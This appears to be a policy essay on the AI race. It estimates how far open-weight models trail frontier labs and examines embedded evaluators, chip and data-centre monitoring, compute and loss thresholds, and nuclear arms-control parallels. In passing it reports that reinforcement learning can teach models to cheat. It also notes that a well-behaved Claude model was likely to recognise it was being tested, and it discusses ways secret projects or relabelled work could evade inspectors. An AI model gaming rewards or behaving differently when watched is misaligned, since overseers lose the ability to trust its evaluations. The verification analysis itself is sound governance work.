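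That would have worked only if nobody else had mounted a serious challenge. Scott's email suggests that Microsoft would have tried, and Musk had wanted his own AI company since at least 2014. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer in *Book review* isn't convinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are have cooperated on nuclear weapons. Treaties between states are only loosely comparable with a market that any rich company can enter, but the reviewer is right that Musk and Altman's reasons for starting OpenAI had little to do with China.

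In the darker version, DeepMind also stays ahead, but Google rather than Hassabis decides what happens to its work. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. A review of the same book in The Wire notes that attempts to govern AI failed at both DeepMind and OpenAI. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Google said his new role was an expanded one, but three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the change moved power from DeepMind in London to Google's headquarters. By then Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so without a race he might have stayed in charge. Still, the episode shows that a careful founder can't guarantee who will control the technology later.

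Whether the race is better than having a single leader depends on how bad a person thinks a disaster would be compared with a leader gaining lasting, unchecked control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single leader would have had a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of gaining such control, and that the race has changed these to 25% and 15%. The race then adds 15 percentage points to the risk of disaster and takes 25 off the risk of unchecked control, so it is better only if someone thinks unchecked control is more than 60% as bad as a disaster (15 ÷ 25).

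The founders' case also depends on the race ending with several powers that can restrain one another. If the race is likely to produce a single winner anyway, and lowers the chance of unchecked control only from 40% to 30%, the threshold rises to 150%. A person would then have to fear domination more than disaster to think founding OpenAI was a good idea.

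## How large the leaders' margin is and whether restraint can be checked

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If so, a lead gives them a fixed amount of time to spend on safety. A company that is three months ahead can stop for three months before a rival at full speed catches up. If it works at half speed instead, the rival needs six months to catch up, but the company makes three months' worth of progress in that time, so it still gains three months.

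The size of the lead also determines how quickly inspectors have to detect cheating. If two rivals agree to stop and one secretly carries on, the honest one loses a month of its lead for every month the cheating goes unnoticed. A quarterly inspection could come too late if the lead is only three months.

### Estimates of the lead

Outsiders can't test a company's secret models, so they compare published ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

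The lag depends on when someone measures it. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Other estimates use the same basic method with different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results on general ability and hacking. UK AISI gave models short hacking tasks and long attacks on simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

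| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| **Raschka, December 2026** | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| **Epoch AI, May 2026** | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| **UK AISI, model from June 2026** | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| **Epoch AI, October 2026** | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| ***How far behind are open models?*** | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
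| ***How far behind are open models?*** | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates understate the leaders' margin. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, and the score then overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar work. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the plausible range for the true gap.

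Gaps also change suddenly when a leading company releases a model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that Kimi was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of that change may come from differences in the tests between versions of the index.

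### Secret models, copying and theft

These figures compare what companies have released. Both sides have reasons to hold their best models back, so none of the figures measures the American lead over China.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the scores of three unreleased models, which Anthropic's chief science officer published in December. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, a model the company had in September scored 181.8. Fable 5.2, the best model it had released by December, came out in November and scored 179.4. Anthropic was therefore about two months ahead of its own public products. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so these two months shouldn't be added to the lead over China.

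The same figures suggest that a single company has even less time than the country does. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 176.4, slightly below a Claude model from September. That puts OpenAI about two months behind, but this overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one, and because OpenAI had a stronger model that it hadn't released.

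Copying makes the lead harder to interpret. A follower can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, which requires fewer resources than discovering everything for itself. This shortens the measured lag but makes the follower dependent on the leader. If Chinese developers get much of their progress this way, they would slow down when American companies did, and the Americans could pause for longer than their lead suggests without losing it. The Chinese developers wouldn't slow down if they mostly rely on their own research, and released models don't show which is the case.

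Theft could eliminate the lead. Someone who stole the weights of Anthropic's best model would immediately have that model, although they would still need chips to run it and wouldn't necessarily know how to build the next one. RAND found that no company can yet keep out the most capable state hackers, so the risk of theft is a serious weakness in any plan to use a lead for safety work.

A model that trails the leaders can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the Chinese model in its October comparison, could create working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. When a closed model gains a dangerous skill, its developer can restrict who uses it, but defenders may have only half a year before an open model with the same skill is available to everyone.

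### What a lead in months is worth

Months are a poor measure of capability unless we know how quickly AI is improving. The testing group METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If both sides are on that trend, the leader's horizon exceeds the follower's by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by 3.6:

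- **Three-month lead:** 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8
- **Six-month lead:** 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The best public models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tests. A follower three months behind would manage tasks of up to about 15 hours, and one six months behind would manage up to about eight and a half.

These ratios are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the factor for a six-month lead between about 2.9 and 3.6. But a systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

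METR's measure works best for tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success takes judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times those of the tasks that models complete at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A lead on METR's tasks may therefore give a company less of an advantage in its real research.

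A time horizon also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each side can run, how well it protects them, or how quickly its companies and armed forces put them to use. A country with a slightly worse model but ten times as many chips could have the military advantage.

If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same length means a larger gap in ability but gives no extra time for safety work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Anthropic could halve its pace without losing any of its lead if China's developers were still moving at the old speed, but Kimi's short lag gives little reason to assume that they are.

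### What evaluators inside a company can see

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying a promise to slow down. They can test a model before its release, read training records and ask staff what has changed.

METR's staff began this work at Anthropic in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

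Their access has already let them estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which outsiders could not have worked out from released models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Although METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal that the redactions mattered, readers have to take its word for much of the reasoning.

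Anthropic redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. This is a fair concern, and there is a second one: in the 2013 race model, teams that know each other's capabilities often take more risks. An evaluator who sees everything and publishes only whether a company has kept its promise could avoid both problems. In November, by contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's models, including an unreleased one. He admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

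Secrecy works only if rivals trust the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) thinks they shouldn't trust METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. A team chosen by several competitors, or by a government, would address most of these objections.

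Evaluators can't find a project in a company or country that hasn't let them in. Even inside a company, six people can miss work that managers keep from them.

### Watching data centres and chips

Governments could look for hidden projects by tracking the computers such projects need. They could require companies to declare large data centres and training runs, and require cloud providers to report customers who rent thousands of chips. Inspectors could then compare these reports with chip sales, electricity use and satellite photographs.

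This would work best for very large projects. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its maximum performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days and draw perhaps 45 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would need about 3,200 chips and less than 5 megawatts. An installation of that size is easy to mistake for an ordinary data centre or to hide in one.

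Monitoring of this kind can show roughly how large a cluster is, but not what it is used for. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, is especially hard to spot because much of the work is generating answers, which the model also does for customers.

Checks built into the chips could fill some of that gap. A trusted computer can verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't detect forbidden work on a chip that is where it should be.

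In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI developers train. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the whole run. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the declared training. If they sampled enough chips, they would probably catch a large undeclared run without reading every record.

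The checks would have to withstand tampering by a state that has the chips in its own buildings. They also would not cover the many chips already in use without them, or any chips China makes for itself. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would be easier to cover, because the host country could inspect them.

### Why a cap on computing power may fail

Computing power appeals to regulators because it is easier to measure than intelligence. California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for their rules on frontier models. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

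Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the post with Anthropic's unreleased scores, that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability, so the size of a training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run. His colleague Sam McCandlish wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

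Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 10²⁵ in three years. In the example above, the number of chips needed for a 90-day run would fall from about 96,000 to 3,600. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to monitor more and more data centres that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

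This is a problem for international agreements too. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Plan A, a proposed joint slowdown, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the algorithms helps secret projects. A reply notes that Anthropic said "most", not all, of its models were below 10²⁶, so its strongest may have used more. Monitoring large clusters may therefore still catch the most dangerous projects for a while.

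Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. A cap on everything a company spends on improving its models could therefore work better than a cap on each run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define what such a cap would cover. This is difficult because a company could relabel capability research as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability work, even though this would sometimes restrict harmless projects. Someone inside the company would have to check the labels.

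Pachocki instead proposed a limit on pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, OpenAI's measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms, but it doesn't reflect training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

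Developers could also make a model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a loss limit would do some good as part of a wider set of rules.

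Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to the limit by using more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better. This is weak evidence, because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He would use loss as an early warning, alongside tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants people to track how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

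### What nuclear inspectors counted

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can verify limits on each other's most dangerous technology if they agree on something to count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers each had. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and neither allowed inspectors in.

The treaty didn't limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile, and their arsenals grew. A limit on the size of training runs could go wrong in the same way if developers got more capability out of each run.

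Later treaties allowed on-site inspections. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and inspectors from each country lived beside a missile factory in the other. They resembled embedded evaluators, except that each side sent its own inspectors and could not dismiss the other's without breaking the treaty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, counts nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build a bomb. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Many countries have since given the agency wider access. AI evaluators invited into known companies would miss undeclared projects elsewhere, as the inspectors did in Iraq.

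Like nuclear material, the most advanced chips come from only a few producers, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. In other ways, restraint in AI is harder to check than nuclear disarmament. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium however well it is designed, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it being cut up, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. Chips also have far more everyday uses than plutonium, so their presence proves little.

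Arms control was also slow. The talks that led to the 1987 treaty began in 1981, and the Soviet Union walked out for more than a year. Neither side could have won the Cold War in that time by building faster, but an AI developer with a six-month lead would lose it by waiting six years for an agreement.
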